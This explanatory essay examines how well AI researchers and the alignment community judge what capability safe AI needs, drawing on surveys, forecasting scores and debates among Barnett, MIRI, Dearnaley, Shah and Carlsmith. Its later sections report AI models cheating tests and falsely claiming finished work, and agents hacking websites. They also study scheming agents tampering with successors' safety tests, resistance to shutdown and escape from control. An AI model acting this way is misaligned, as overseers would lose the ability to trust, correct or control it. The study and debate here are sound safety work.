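# How well AI researchers and the alignment community can judge what capability safe AI needs

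## What the question means and how a judgement can be tested

People who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what would make it safe. Some think an AI must first become capable enough, above all at understanding what people value, because a system that misreads its instructions will do damage whatever its makers intended. Others think that such understanding does not make an AI safe, or that each gain in capability adds to the danger. Most outsiders cannot settle this themselves, so they turn to AI researchers and the "alignment community", the loose network of people who work on, fund or closely follow the problem of getting AI to do what people want. Evidence can help show whether these two groups are in a position to know the answer.

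Suppose a bakery owner tells an AI assistant to cut costs and gives it access to the accounts and supplier contracts. The assistant could cancel the fire insurance or switch to a cheaper flour that contains an undeclared allergen. The owner would never accept either, but didn't think to forbid them. To do the job properly, the assistant has to work out many requirements that the owner didn't state.

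Suppose the AI can answer correctly, whenever it is asked, whether the owner would mind losing the insurance. It may still cancel the policy if its training rewarded only a lower monthly total.

### Knowing what people want, and acting on it

Value understanding is an AI's ability to predict and explain what people want and what they consider right, whether or not the AI acts on that knowledge. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, or what is good for people. Capability covers whatever tasks a system can carry out, so value understanding is one capability among many. The bakery assistant that gives the right answer about the insurance and then cancels it has value understanding but lacks alignment. Researchers disagree about how often systems have one without the other in practice, and whether enough understanding would make a system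 aligned.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "alignment". Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, separate three ideals that researchers pursue under that name. Under "task reliability", an AI is aligned if it does what its users want, and any shortfall from fully competent output counts as misalignment. Under "social judiciousness", an AI is misaligned if its outputs create or worsen undesirable trends in society, given the setting where people use it. Under "takeover avoidance", an AI is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world. The main fear is a system that hides its aim until people can no longer interfere.

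The answer about capability depends largely on which of these meanings is chosen. If alignment means task reliability, an AI needs capability to be aligned almost by definition, but if it means takeover avoidance, competence is what makes a misaligned system dangerous. Jha and colleagues distinguish "harms from incompetence" from "harms from misdirected competence", and note that a remedy for one can worsen the other. Reducing a language model's tendency to make things up reduces harm from misinformation, but it also makes the system more competent, which may be undesirable to someone worried about takeover unless there are specific countermeasures. Two researchers can therefore agree on every fact about a given model and still give opposite answers about required capability. They may also disagree about facts. Jha and colleagues think that many who set takeover aside do so because they find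 it implausible, which is a factual belief that could be wrong.

### Floor, ceiling and accepted risk

"The capability needed for safety" can mean a floor, the least capability an AI would need in order to be safe. People who stress the importance of an AI understanding values usually mean a floor. The phrase can also mean a ceiling, the most capability an AI can have before it is unsafe under given safeguards. Someone who believes in both would expect safe systems to lie between them, but that range may be empty.

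Some invented numbers make this concrete. Take three versions of the bakery assistant, and count the serious harms each would cause in 1,000 jobs.

| Capability | Harms from misunderstanding | Harms from misdirected competence | Total | Total if safeguards stop nine in ten of the misdirected harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80 | 1 | 81 | 80.1 |
| Middle | 20 | 10 | 30 | 21 |
| High | 5 | 100 | 105 | 15 |

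An owner who accepts 50 harms per 1,000 jobs and has no safeguards can use only the middle version, because the low one is below the floor and the high one is above the ceiling. With the safeguards, the high version becomes acceptable too. A stricter owner, who accepts 20, can use none of the three without safeguards and only the most capable with them, so for this owner the floor has risen. The thresholds moved because the owner's tolerance for risk and the safeguards changed, while the machines stayed the same. A different safeguard would affect the other column. An assistant that asks before it cancels anything, and that lets its owner stop or correct it (a property called corrigibility), can be acceptable with a poorer understanding of what the owner wants.

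Engineers in older industries state the accepted risk openly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives two examples. In United States aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million.

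Most developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, instead name capabilities that trigger extra safety measures. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), these capability thresholds usually stand in for a statement of acceptable risk. Koessler and colleagues recommend deriving them in steps: decide how likely and how severe a harm is tolerable, model how an AI system could lead to that harm, find the capabilities at which the risk would pass the limit, and choose safeguards that would bring it back under. They concede that estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable, so they recommend that companies rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. These thresholds are ceilings, but the same steps could be used to derive a floor, or minimum level of capability, from the harms of misunderstanding.

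A researcher who declares a model capable enough, or too capable, is combining a technical estimate with a choice about tolerable risk. Knowing how neural networks work gives the researcher no special authority over that choice, and Koessler and colleagues likewise call regulators the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds. The technical estimate is also hard, because capability does not follow a single scale as it does in the table. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of models that became sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step, when one might have expected gradual improvement with size. Such jumps mean that an expert with the right threshold in mind could still fail to see that a system is about to cross it, though the report adds that researchers disagree about how unpredictable the jumps are.

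### Whose judgement

"AI researcher" most often means someone who publishes. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research project AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, invites people with recent papers at leading venues. Since 2023 these have been five large conferences and one journal. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents, and AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the 2024 round. The respondents know how the technology works and how it has progressed, but Grace and colleagues acknowledge that they are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". Few of them specialise in the consequences of very advanced systems. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, only 10.3% of respondents said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human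 machines had been a particular interest of theirs.

Alignment researchers work on getting AI systems to pursue the right things, and on how that might fail. Their work matches the question most closely, but the group is small, and its members often chose the work because they already thought the danger was serious. Members of the alignment community don't have to do research. They include readers of the relevant forums, funders, policy staff and students who organise discussion groups, and some know the arguments very well without ever having trained a model.

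Other definitions of an expert overlap only partly with these. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, accepted people with either at least two years in a relevant role, including government and policy posts, or at least three substantive research contributions. A civil servant could therefore qualify for this study but not be invited to ESPAI. Claims about what experts believe are hard to interpret without knowing how the experts were selected.

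A survey's summary figure also depends on whether it is a median or a mean. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, and the mean is their sum divided by the number of answers. If five people put the chance of a disaster at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 72%, the median is 5% but the mean is 18%, because the one very high answer raises only the mean. ESPAI asks for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, which is a question about outcomes and does not mention required capability. In the 2024 round the mean answer was again higher than the median, at 18.3% compared with 10%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey.

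Neither figure shows how much people disagree. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a short list of famous maths problems) by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30%. When answers vary this widely, many of them must be far wrong. AI Impacts notes of its own respondents that this leaves open whether the group's combined answer is accurate.

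### Four tests

No one knows how capable a safe AI has to be, so the experts' answers can only be tested indirectly. Each indirect test can detect a different fault.

The easiest test is to ask the same question in different words. Grace and colleagues gave random halves of their sample two versions of each question about timing, so any gap beyond chance had to come from the wording. One half named the year by which an event would reach a given probability, and the other half named the probability for a given year. One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the two halves put a 50% chance of it 17 and 34 years away. For required capability, one could ask half of a sample how capable an AI must become before it is safe, and the other half how capable it can become before it stops being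 safe, then check whether the answers leave a coherent range. A group that fails such a test has no settled view to report, but passing is weaker evidence because people can be consistently wrong.

Another check is whether respondents know the ideas the question depends on. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how well they knew particular terms. One was "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. In the detailed results, 63% had at most heard of it, as had 70% of academics. (The abstract's claim that only 21% had heard of it is inconsistent with these results.) For "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check, the figure was 58%. The safety researchers knew these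 terms better but were somewhat less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts. This comparison is only suggestive, because they made up just 9.3% of the sample, about ten people at most, and most of them came from a single fellowship programme.

People can overstate their knowledge when they assess it themselves. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), machine-learning researchers reported moderate familiarity, on average, with "AI safety", but the survey described the term broadly enough to include making systems more robust and trustworthy. Field's questions about named concepts are a stricter test of knowledge, but knowing a concept is not evidence that it is correct. Field found that the least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such terms. That pattern would appear whether knowledge produced concern or concerned people sought out the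 literature.

Agreement between groups is better evidence when they reached their views separately, since ten people who took the same argument from the same book provide roughly one opinion. Jha and colleagues cite an analysis by Roytburg and Miller (2025) which found that researchers in AI safety and in AI ethics mostly cite their own side, so agreement between the two camps about required capability would be stronger evidence than agreement within either. Comparing groups also requires asking them the same question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience of an event at Harvard University answered an adapted version of ESPAI's extinction question. The mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. The audience was self-selected, but the wording and answer format also differed and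 the surveys were more than two years apart, so the results don't show how much of the gap is due to the difference in respondents.

The remaining test is track record, or whether the same people have been right about questions that have since resolved. AI Digest ran a survey in which people forecast AI progress during 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the forecasts with events. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise at other levels. Calibration alone isn't enough, because someone who knows that a fifth of a certain kind of event happen can be perfectly calibrated by saying 20% every time, without distinguishing the events that are more likely from those that are less likely.

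The Brier score takes in both qualities. For each question, subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) from the stated probability, square the difference, and average over all N questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

A Brier score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Suppose a forecaster gave 80% to an event that happened, and 60% and 10% to two that did not. The squared errors are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 and (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01. They add up to 0.41, mostly because of the 60% forecast, and dividing by three gives a score of about 0.137. Answering 50% to everything would score 0.25, so this forecaster did better than that, but three questions are far too few to tell skill from luck.

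This is the only one of the four tests that compares opinions with what actually happens, but the questions that resolve quickly are about things like benchmark scores and release dates. A person may be excellent at forecasting those and have no particular insight into whether a system that understands its owner will also do what the owner wishes. Small probabilities of disaster are even harder to score. If a disaster does not occur, someone who gave it a 5% chance scores 0.0025 and someone who gave it 10% scores 0.01. That difference would be meaningful only over a great many comparable events, which do not exist for human extinction.

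## Arguments about how well an AI must understand human values

The large surveys don't cover what capability safe AI needs, so people in the field explain their views on it mostly in essays, talks and long comment threads, where they argue with one another. A reader can check what each argument assumes and whether the person making it would find out if it were wrong.

### Whether ordinary understanding is enough

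Much early writing on AI risk described a hypothetical machine that follows its instructions literally. In a parable by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be further from its centre, and a genie grants the wish by throwing her out. The wisher forgot to ask that she survive. Researchers at MIRI, one of the oldest organisations working on AI risk, used the term "value identification" for the underlying problem of giving a machine some way to tell good outcomes from bad ones across everything people care about.

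Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, claimed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, had gone a long way towards solving this problem. It gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what its user meant. Barnett accepted that MIRI had always expected an advanced AI to understand human values, but an AI can understand them and still keep quiet or lie. GPT-4 impressed him because people could describe an outcome to it and learn, about as reliably as from an average person, whether that outcome was good. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about good outcomes. But if he is right, a safe AI needs to understand human values roughly as well as an ordinary adult does, and AI systems were close to that in 2023.

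Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleagues Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger reply that the hard part was always making an AI care about human values. Soares says that most of the problem is getting a powerful mind to pursue any chosen goal at all, and much less of it is choosing the goal. MIRI's 2017 research agenda, which Barnett quotes, gives the example of people who use contraceptives even though they know that natural selection "intended" sexual pleasure to serve reproduction. An AI could likewise understand what its makers intended without being motivated to do it.

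Barnett answers that MIRI used to describe both parts as hard. In a 2017 talk, Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this a fairly realistic picture of AI, and said Mickey's instructions had left out other things Mickey cared about. The broom does care about the goal it was given, so the example shows a failure to specify the goal.

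This dispute over old texts offers a rare check on the community's foresight. Bensinger has conceded that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, before it could match people in general science. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised a remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Anyone who believed that would expect good language skills to come too late to help with alignment. Their early arrival matters because estimates of how capable a safe AI must be depend heavily on the order in which capabilities arrive. Seth Herd, in a review posted under the essay, wrote that the debate "essentially failed to make progress", and Barnett admitted a year later that his careless wording had invited misreading.

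Neither side had a decisive test of whether GPT-4 cared about human values. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a collection of his brief posts, Barnett allows that the model might only predict human morality, but he finds it more plausible that good behaviour generalises, as other trained properties do. He adds that this doesn't prove that AIs smarter than people will be easy to align. MIRI's side can maintain their objection however well a model behaves, because a well-behaved model looks the same whether or not it cares. They may be right, but if they are wrong, experience with present systems can do little to correct them.

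Another old worry, which Barnett mentions only briefly, may matter more for the required capability. This is "edge instantiation", in which a system that searches for the highest-scoring outcome tends to land on a strange one that the scoring gets wrong. Suppose an AI judges plans as well as a sensible adult but wildly overrates one in a thousand. If it considers ten plans, it has about a 1% chance of meeting an overrated one. If it considers 10,000, it will almost certainly meet several, and since it picks the highest score, it will probably choose one of them. Its understanding of values is the same in both cases, so how much understanding is enough depends on how hard the system searches. Barnett's evidence comes from systems that do relatively little searching.

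### An AI that corrects its own values

Roger Dearnaley thinks that an AI's values need not be right at the start. By full alignment he means that the AI makes the decisions people would agree with if they were well informed and thinking clearly. He argues that this state has a "basin of attraction", meaning that an AI that starts close enough to it will end up there, as a marble dropped anywhere in a bowl rolls to the bottom. In an older version of the idea, engineers would build a "value learner", an AI that treats what people want as an open question and keeps investigating it. Dearnaley adds that a capable AI that started close enough to alignment would work out for itself that it ought to become a value learner.

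He sets three conditions. The AI must be willing to revise whatever it uses to rank outcomes, and must stay willing after each revision. It must aim the revisions at what people want, which requires it to know that they want it aligned (he considers this fairly obvious) and to care. And the revisions must, on balance, bring it closer to what people want, without ever moving it so far away that later revisions stop bringing it closer. He regards this last part as a large research project that draws on AI engineering and most of the human sciences, so an AI less capable than a useful research assistant could not manage it.

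Dearnaley wrote out the AI's reasoning in 23 steps and listed the background knowledge for each, to find out how much the AI would have to know. The main steps are as follows.

| What the AI has to accept | Knowledge it needs, according to Dearnaley |
|---|---|
| It is a limited agent, so it makes mistakes that a more capable version of it would avoid | Self-awareness, probabilistic reasoning, the limits of computation |
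| Living things get their purposes from evolution, and made things get theirs from their makers | Evolutionary theory, engineering design, the problem of deriving "ought" from "is" |
| Its makers were fallible and the technology was young, so U probably has flaws | The history of AI, surveys of AI experts |
| Its purpose is to do what its makers would have wanted if they had been more capable | Engineering design, the theory of acting on another's behalf |
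| Its makers would be horrified by human extinction | Biology, evolutionary psychology |
| U will always favour keeping U, so the AI must judge any replacement by evidence about what people want | Mathematical logic, probabilistic reasoning, AI engineering, an outline of the human sciences |
| A bad revision could be catastrophic, so people should have an emergency shutdown and the AI should comply with it | AI engineering, AI safety |
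| Whatever replaces U must still accept this argument | The theory of repeated processes |

One entry is slightly circular for present purposes: the AI is to learn that it probably has flaws partly from surveys of AI experts.

In 2024 Dearnaley tested GPT-4 on the steps of the argument he thought most contentious. When discussing purpose, the model gave most of the argument but mixed in spiritual and philosophical senses of the word. It could explain why selfishness makes sense in a living thing but is a fault in an artificial one. It understood the basics of replacing U, but missed that judging the change by either the old or the new values would always favor whichever values were used. He concluded that GPT-4 was close to the basin and perhaps not quite inside. This was one person's informal trial, with no scoring scheme, and it tested only whether GPT-4 could reproduce the reasoning, which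 is a matter of understanding values. Dearnaley says an AI must already be roughly aligned to meet the condition about caring, which the trial did not test.

He also noted that GPT-4 was not reliable enough for a 23-step argument. If an AI gets each step right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all 23 right about 31% of the time. At 99% per step, this rises to 79%. Newer models reason much more reliably, so this obstacle has probably shrunk. It is also the only one on his list that better reasoning clearly removes.

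Dearnaley calls the claim about purpose the key step, but it looks like the weakest. A hammer is for driving nails because someone made it for that, which is a fact about the maker. An intelligent tool that learned the same fact about itself would still need some reason to act on it. The contraception example is also awkward for him. He defines a living thing's purpose by what helps it pass on its genes, yet people who understand evolution well have small families and don't feel that they are malfunctioning. He answers that doubters are treating an AI as if it were alive, but their doubt holds if the AI has any aim besides its makers'.

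He concedes much of this. An AI as self-interested as an evolved creature might agree that it was a mistake and still not want to change, and he thinks that training on human writing is very likely to produce such an AI unless developers prevent it. The argument would persuade only an AI whose concern for its makers already outweighs its self-interest, and the reasoning about purpose adds little to that concern. He accordingly claims only that the basin is "of more than infinitesimal size".

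The step about U has a similar gap. Dearnaley says that an AI learns nothing by asking U whether to replace U, because the answer is always no. That is true of an AI that already regards U as a rough estimate of something else. But an AI that simply wants as many paper clips as possible does learn what it needs to know, which is that changing its goal would mean fewer paper clips.

Critics who share MIRI's outlook argue that an AI with half of human values is under no pressure to acquire the rest. They contrast this with capabilities, where whatever makes an AI good at half of all tasks also helps with the other half. They add that an AI with an unrelated goal may work out that behaving well serves that goal, and it will then earn the same rewards in training as an AI with good values. More optimistic researchers reply that training supplies the pressure to acquire the remaining values. For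 example, an AI that has learned never to lie will meet cases in which honesty gets someone killed, and developers will correct it there. These researchers also argue that the feedback becomes more fine-grained as the AI improves.

That reply is plausible as long as people can see the mistakes and correct them. Dearnaley's basin is supposed to help when they no longer can, and at that point the AI's own reflection has to move it toward alignment. An AI that behaves well to serve an unrelated goal is a problem for both accounts, since it would also give excellent answers to Dearnaley's questions.

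The values an AI is supposed to converge on may not be fixed. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) points out that values differ between people, conflict and change over time, and that widely used AI systems may change the values by which people later judge them. Dearnaley allows for some vagueness, since his argument requires only a direction of improvement and no exact end point. It is harder to accommodate a direction that shifts under the AI's own influence. An AI that changed people's wishes while studying them could converge without ever learning what they wanted before it influenced them.

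### Leaving the hard choices to people

An AI might need much less knowledge of values if it deferred to people whenever a choice was difficult. The alignment researchers Stuart Armstrong and Rohin Shah disagreed about how much less. They started from Yudkowsky's thought experiment, in which a very powerful AI has to copy a strawberry without causing havoc. Some people hope to solve the general problem of controlling such an AI first and add human values afterwards.

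Armstrong thinks this order is impossible. An AI that powerful cannot avoid affecting the world, so its makers must want it to avoid large or dangerous effects, and only human values determine which effects those are. He imagines an AI that notices its work has slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Killing every human would displace very little mass by comparison, so a purely physical measure of impact might favour wiping out humanity to keep the planets in place. Armstrong concludes that an AI has to learn human values to be safe, and that learning them well, including how they extend to unfamiliar situations, is almost enough.

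Shah agrees that nobody can define "dangerous" without referring to human values, but thinks very little follows from this. GPT-3, a much weaker model than GPT-4, already contained a lot of information about what people value. He thinks a safe AI needs to know about as much about human values as a well-meaning personal assistant would. Armstrong asks what an AI should do if its actions will decide which of two untested AI designs people end up using. Shah answers that it should explain the options and ask. If people's answer depends on the order of the questions, the AI can ask how they would like the questions to be put. When an AI fails because it did not know some human value, he expects that the situation will be rare, that asking would have solved the problem, or that little was at stake.

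Another participant added that an AI might need many hours of video to learn what most people find acceptable, but that making it want to stay within those limits need not get harder as the limits get more complicated. In this participant's view, learning one person's exact preferences, oddities included, would take much more work.

Shah's argument seems stronger, at least for language models. Armstrong shows that an AI with no grasp of human values would be unsafe, but language models have had some grasp of them for years. The remaining question is whether an AI can tell which choices to refer to people, which is the understanding of values that matters for a deferential AI. The bakery assistant that buys flour with an undeclared allergen doesn't ask its owner first because it doesn't realize there is anything to ask about.

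Another participant in the same thread worried about harms that deference would not prevent, such as arguments so skilfully optimised to persuade that people could no longer trust their own conclusions. Shah estimated that failures of "intent alignment", in which an AI is not trying to do what its user wants, were 100 times as likely as AI persuasion to pose an existential problem. The other participant estimated that they were between one and five times as likely. If failed intent alignment carries a 10% risk, Shah's ratio implies a 0.1% risk from persuasion, a figure he accepted as about right, while the other participant's ratio implies a risk between 2% and 10%.

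Two people who knew the same arguments, and had just explained their reasons to each other at length, gave probabilities that differed by a factor of at least 20. Shah had called his figures "very fake" beforehand, and had said that if they favoured the other view, he would probably distrust them and keep his opinion. That may be sensible, but it suggests that such probabilities, including those in surveys, often express a judgement reached in some other way. Shah conceded that people who are unsure of their own values are easier to threaten, so an AI with full knowledge of values could prevent some harms that a merely obedient one could not.

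Großmann argues that obedient AI systems, each doing what its user intends, can still cause harm together through competition and feedback between them. If "safe" means that society comes to no serious harm, then no single system can guarantee safety, however well it understands human values. He also warns against defining alignment by eventual results. Suppose an AI in the year 2000 had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for engineers who requested it and were delighted with the result. If transformers later did great damage, that AI would count as misaligned under a definition based only on consequences, even though it could not have foreseen the damage. Anyone asking what capability safe AI needs therefore has to specify in advance which harms count and what the AI could have foreseen.

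### An AI that can do alignment research

In a December 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, based the standard on the ability to do alignment research. He wants AIs that do this research better than people and are at least as trustworthy, so that human researchers can hand the work over to them. Such an AI must be an excellent scientist, but it doesn't need perfect values, because it only has to make the next generation safe, and that generation can do the same for its successor. On this view, the minimum capability is high but has little to do with everyday moral judgement.

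Automating alignment research is attractive because, if each generation of AI is only slightly more capable than the last, the old one may be able to do the research needed to align the new one. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan before criticising it. Developers first confirm that their AI agents are not scheming, which means pursuing a hidden objective. The agents then run experiments and help assess whether their successors are scheming. Once the agents outperform people at every relevant task, they take over the main responsibility for research.

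Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that using AI agents to do alignment research could end in disaster even if no agent ever schemes. Unlike proving a theorem, some research tasks lack clear criteria for success, and human judgement about them is systematically flawed. One example is deciding what an honesty test on one model implies about a more powerful model. Agents trained on people's ratings of such work learn to produce what looks right to people, so the errors that remain are the ones people tend to miss. Some will also be mistakes that no human would make and no reviewer would look for, such as giving a file a name that tells the model under test that it is being tested for scheming.

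Developers' own reports show related behaviour. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and in 29% of samples OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that people can currently catch many such errors quite easily, but are concerned about harder tasks.

Even correct findings can mislead when researchers combine them. Suppose each of ten papers doubles the odds that a new model is safe. Starting from even odds, ten independent papers give odds of 1,024 to 1, or a risk of about 0.1%. If all ten rest on the same doubtful assumption, they may provide little more evidence than one paper, which gives odds of two to one, or a risk of 33%. AI agents that share training data and a common design are especially likely to share assumptions, and they can write papers much faster than people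 can check them for shared assumptions.

Other sciences recover from bad judgement because experiments eventually expose it. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that an invisible medium carried light, and they gave up the idea only when the evidence went against it. In alignment, releasing a dangerous system may be the experiment that exposes the error. The leading remedies are to train agents on easier tasks and rely on the skill carrying over to harder ones, or to break hard judgements into parts that people can check (a form of scalable oversight). Bowkis and colleagues find unsolved problems in both.

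Bowkis and colleagues support their argument with illustrations, and nobody has yet measured whether AI-written alignment research contains more hidden errors than human work of the same difficulty. But much of their reasoning also applies to people. Human experts who estimate how capable a safe AI must be also work without clear criteria, rely on correlated evidence, and have no safe way to find out that they were wrong. Bowkis and colleagues say that such errors arise whether people or machines do the work. By this reasoning, expert judgement is weakest on the question of when to hand alignment research over to AI.

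Companies have already begun to hand work over to AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the evaluation group Apollo Research, cites Anthropic's estimate that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and staff review about 50 of them. People still set the overall direction and decide what to release. Someone at each company is therefore already judging, task by task, that the AI is capable and trustworthy enough, even if they have no general theory of how capable and trustworthy it must be.

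### Capability as the danger

The skill that lets an AI improve its successor also lets it sabotage the successor. Pistillo and colleagues describe a "misalignment cycle", in which a misaligned agent influences the next model's training or tampers with its safety tests, and each generation inherits the misalignment while becoming more capable. People who reason this way look for an upper limit on how capable an AI can safely be.

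Yudkowsky and Soares take this furthest in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As Carlsmith reconstructs the argument, current methods will produce AIs with a mix of strange drives that happened to earn rewards in training. People would find such an AI's preferred world worthless, and a superintelligent AI could create it. Understanding human values better wouldn't help, because the AI would know what people want and prefer something else.

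Carlsmith finds the strange drives plausible, though he notes that models trained on human writing at least have human concepts available, whereas evolving animals never had the concept of genetic fitness. He mainly disputes how dangerous such drives would be. In his essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* (2025), he says that alien motives worry him less than they worry Yudkowsky and Soares, especially in AIs of intermediate capability. He argues that motives have to be almost exactly right only in a system that pursues long-term goals as hard as it can, and he doesn't think anyone needs to build one. In his talk he compared such a system to a dictator of the universe. A human dictator with that much power would be alarming too, so being human-like would not make the system safe.

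Carlsmith would settle for an AI that follows instructions and refuses certain acts outright, such as resisting shutdown or copying itself out of its makers' control. An honest person similarly refuses to lie, rather than calculating how to minimise the total number of lies in the world, and two people with slightly different ideas of honesty can both be safe to deal with. Carlsmith knows of no argument that corrigibility is fragile in the way a goal pursued without limit would be. He compares the situation to image classifiers, which can be tricked into labelling a picture of a gorilla as a school bus but still work well on most new pictures. An AI can likewise behave strangely in many situations and still be safe in those where it could do terrible harm.

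One audience member pointed out to Carlsmith that strange errors are much more common when a system searches for extreme options, which was also a problem for Barnett's ordinary human judgement. Carlsmith called this a good place to look for trouble. An AI with a long-term goal might also search for ways around its own prohibitions. Carlsmith said only that it was not clear to him that blocking enough of those routes is hard.

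Another questioner described a company that has two months to adopt an AI design invented the week before, because a rival has stolen the old one. Carlsmith agreed that safety methods developed for the old design might well fail on the new one. He would avoid giving an AI new powers and new abilities at the same time. He said that if someone had made a working copy of a human brain, it would be wise to get to know it before trusting it with a dangerous job. Giving it an intelligence-enhancing drug just as it started the job would be foolish, he said. The ceiling then depends on how quickly capability is rising as well as on its level.

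He also pointed out that, by December 2025, no model had been caught reasoning that it was an alien, that its ideal world was worthless to people and that it should therefore take over. He thought people who expected this should take note. Pistillo and colleagues mention that AI agents have since tried to hack government websites and outside companies. There is therefore more bad behaviour on record than when he spoke, but whether it is what the alien-motives argument predicts depends on what the agents were after.

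Carlsmith shows that "strange" does not entail "catastrophic". He doesn't say at what level of capability the danger begins, and neither side has a theory of generalisation that could be used to calculate it. He suspects that MIRI's researchers grew up with the idea of an AI that becomes all-powerful almost overnight, and that this idea still influences their conclusions. When a questioner suggested that he was caricaturing their views, he admitted that he had played "fast and loose". He also accepted as fair the objection that Yudkowsky and Soares have themselves recommended corrigible AI for limited tasks in the near term.

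### What each side would want a survey to ask

Researchers asked only "How capable must an AI be before it is safe?" would interpret the question in different ways, so they would need a more specific one.

| Position | Question for a survey |
|---|---|
| Ordinary understanding removes much of the difficulty (Barnett) | How closely must an AI's judgements of outcomes match an average person's before people can rely on them, and how likely is an AI that meets this standard to act on those judgements? |
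| A nearly aligned AI will correct itself (Dearnaley) | If an AI can follow the argument for revising its values and mostly shares its makers' aims, how likely are its revisions to bring it closer to what people want? |
| Deference needs little knowledge of values (Shah) | How often may an AI fail to notice that it should consult someone, for decisions of a stated seriousness? |
| The AI must be able to do alignment research (Carlsmith) | At what level of research skill would you accept an AI's assessment of its successor, and how would you check that assessment for errors that people tend to miss? |
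| The limit is a ceiling (Yudkowsky and Soares) | Under stated safeguards, at what capability does the chance that a flaw in an AI's motives causes a catastrophe exceed a stated limit, and how does the answer change if capability is rising quickly? |

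## Large surveys of published AI researchers

The large surveys of AI researchers contain no questions like these. The closest are in ESPAI. In successive rounds, AI Impacts has shown some respondents a short argument about the dangers of advanced AI by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and asked how important and how difficult the problem is. Other ESPAI questions are about how trustworthy future AI will be and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the 2023 questions were identical to those of 2016 and 2022, so new wording explains little of any change in the answers.

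### Russell's argument

Russell made the argument in 2014 on the website Edge. He worries that machines will become very good at making decisions in pursuit of a goal that people gave them, not that they will become conscious. The goal may not match human values, which are hard to define. A capable enough machine will also try to stay switched on and gather resources, since both help with almost any task. If its goal depends on only some of the things it can change, it will often push the others to extremes. The bakery assistant's goal covers the monthly bill and leaves out allergens, so it has no reason to keep them out of the flour. Russell writes that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", and compares this to the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, which Soares's flooded room is based on.

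Respondents then said whether the argument points at an important problem, how valuable it is to work on that problem today, and how hard the problem is, the last two compared with other problems in AI. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023, 41% called the problem "very important" and another 13% put it "among the most important problems in the field". Respondents did not generally rate work on it as more valuable than work on other problems, but 36% rated it "harder" and 21% "much harder".

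In total, 54% of respondents chose one of the two highest ratings for importance, and 57% chose one of the two highest for difficulty. If everyone answered both questions, the share who did both could be anywhere from 11% (54 + 57 − 100) to 54%. So the published percentages don't establish that most researchers think the problem is both important and unusually hard.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first round of the survey, which already included these questions. According to second-hand figures, the share of respondents answering "among the most important" rose from 5% in 2016 to 20% in 2022, and the share answering "much harder" rose from 9% to 26%. If these figures are right, the shares then fell to 13% and 21% in 2023. Barnett would expect perceived difficulty to fall after GPT-4 appeared, but the fall may be due to chance. Only about 150 people answered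 each of the 2022 questions on extinction. If similar numbers answered these questions, the margin of error on a share of 20% would be about six percentage points either way.

On the value of the work, the second-hand figures rise from 8% to 27%. They probably combine the "more valuable" and "much more valuable" answers, since 27% for "much more valuable" alone would fit badly with the 2023 result. Portfolio's summary of the 2024 round includes no answers to Russell's questions, so it doesn't show whether the fall continued.

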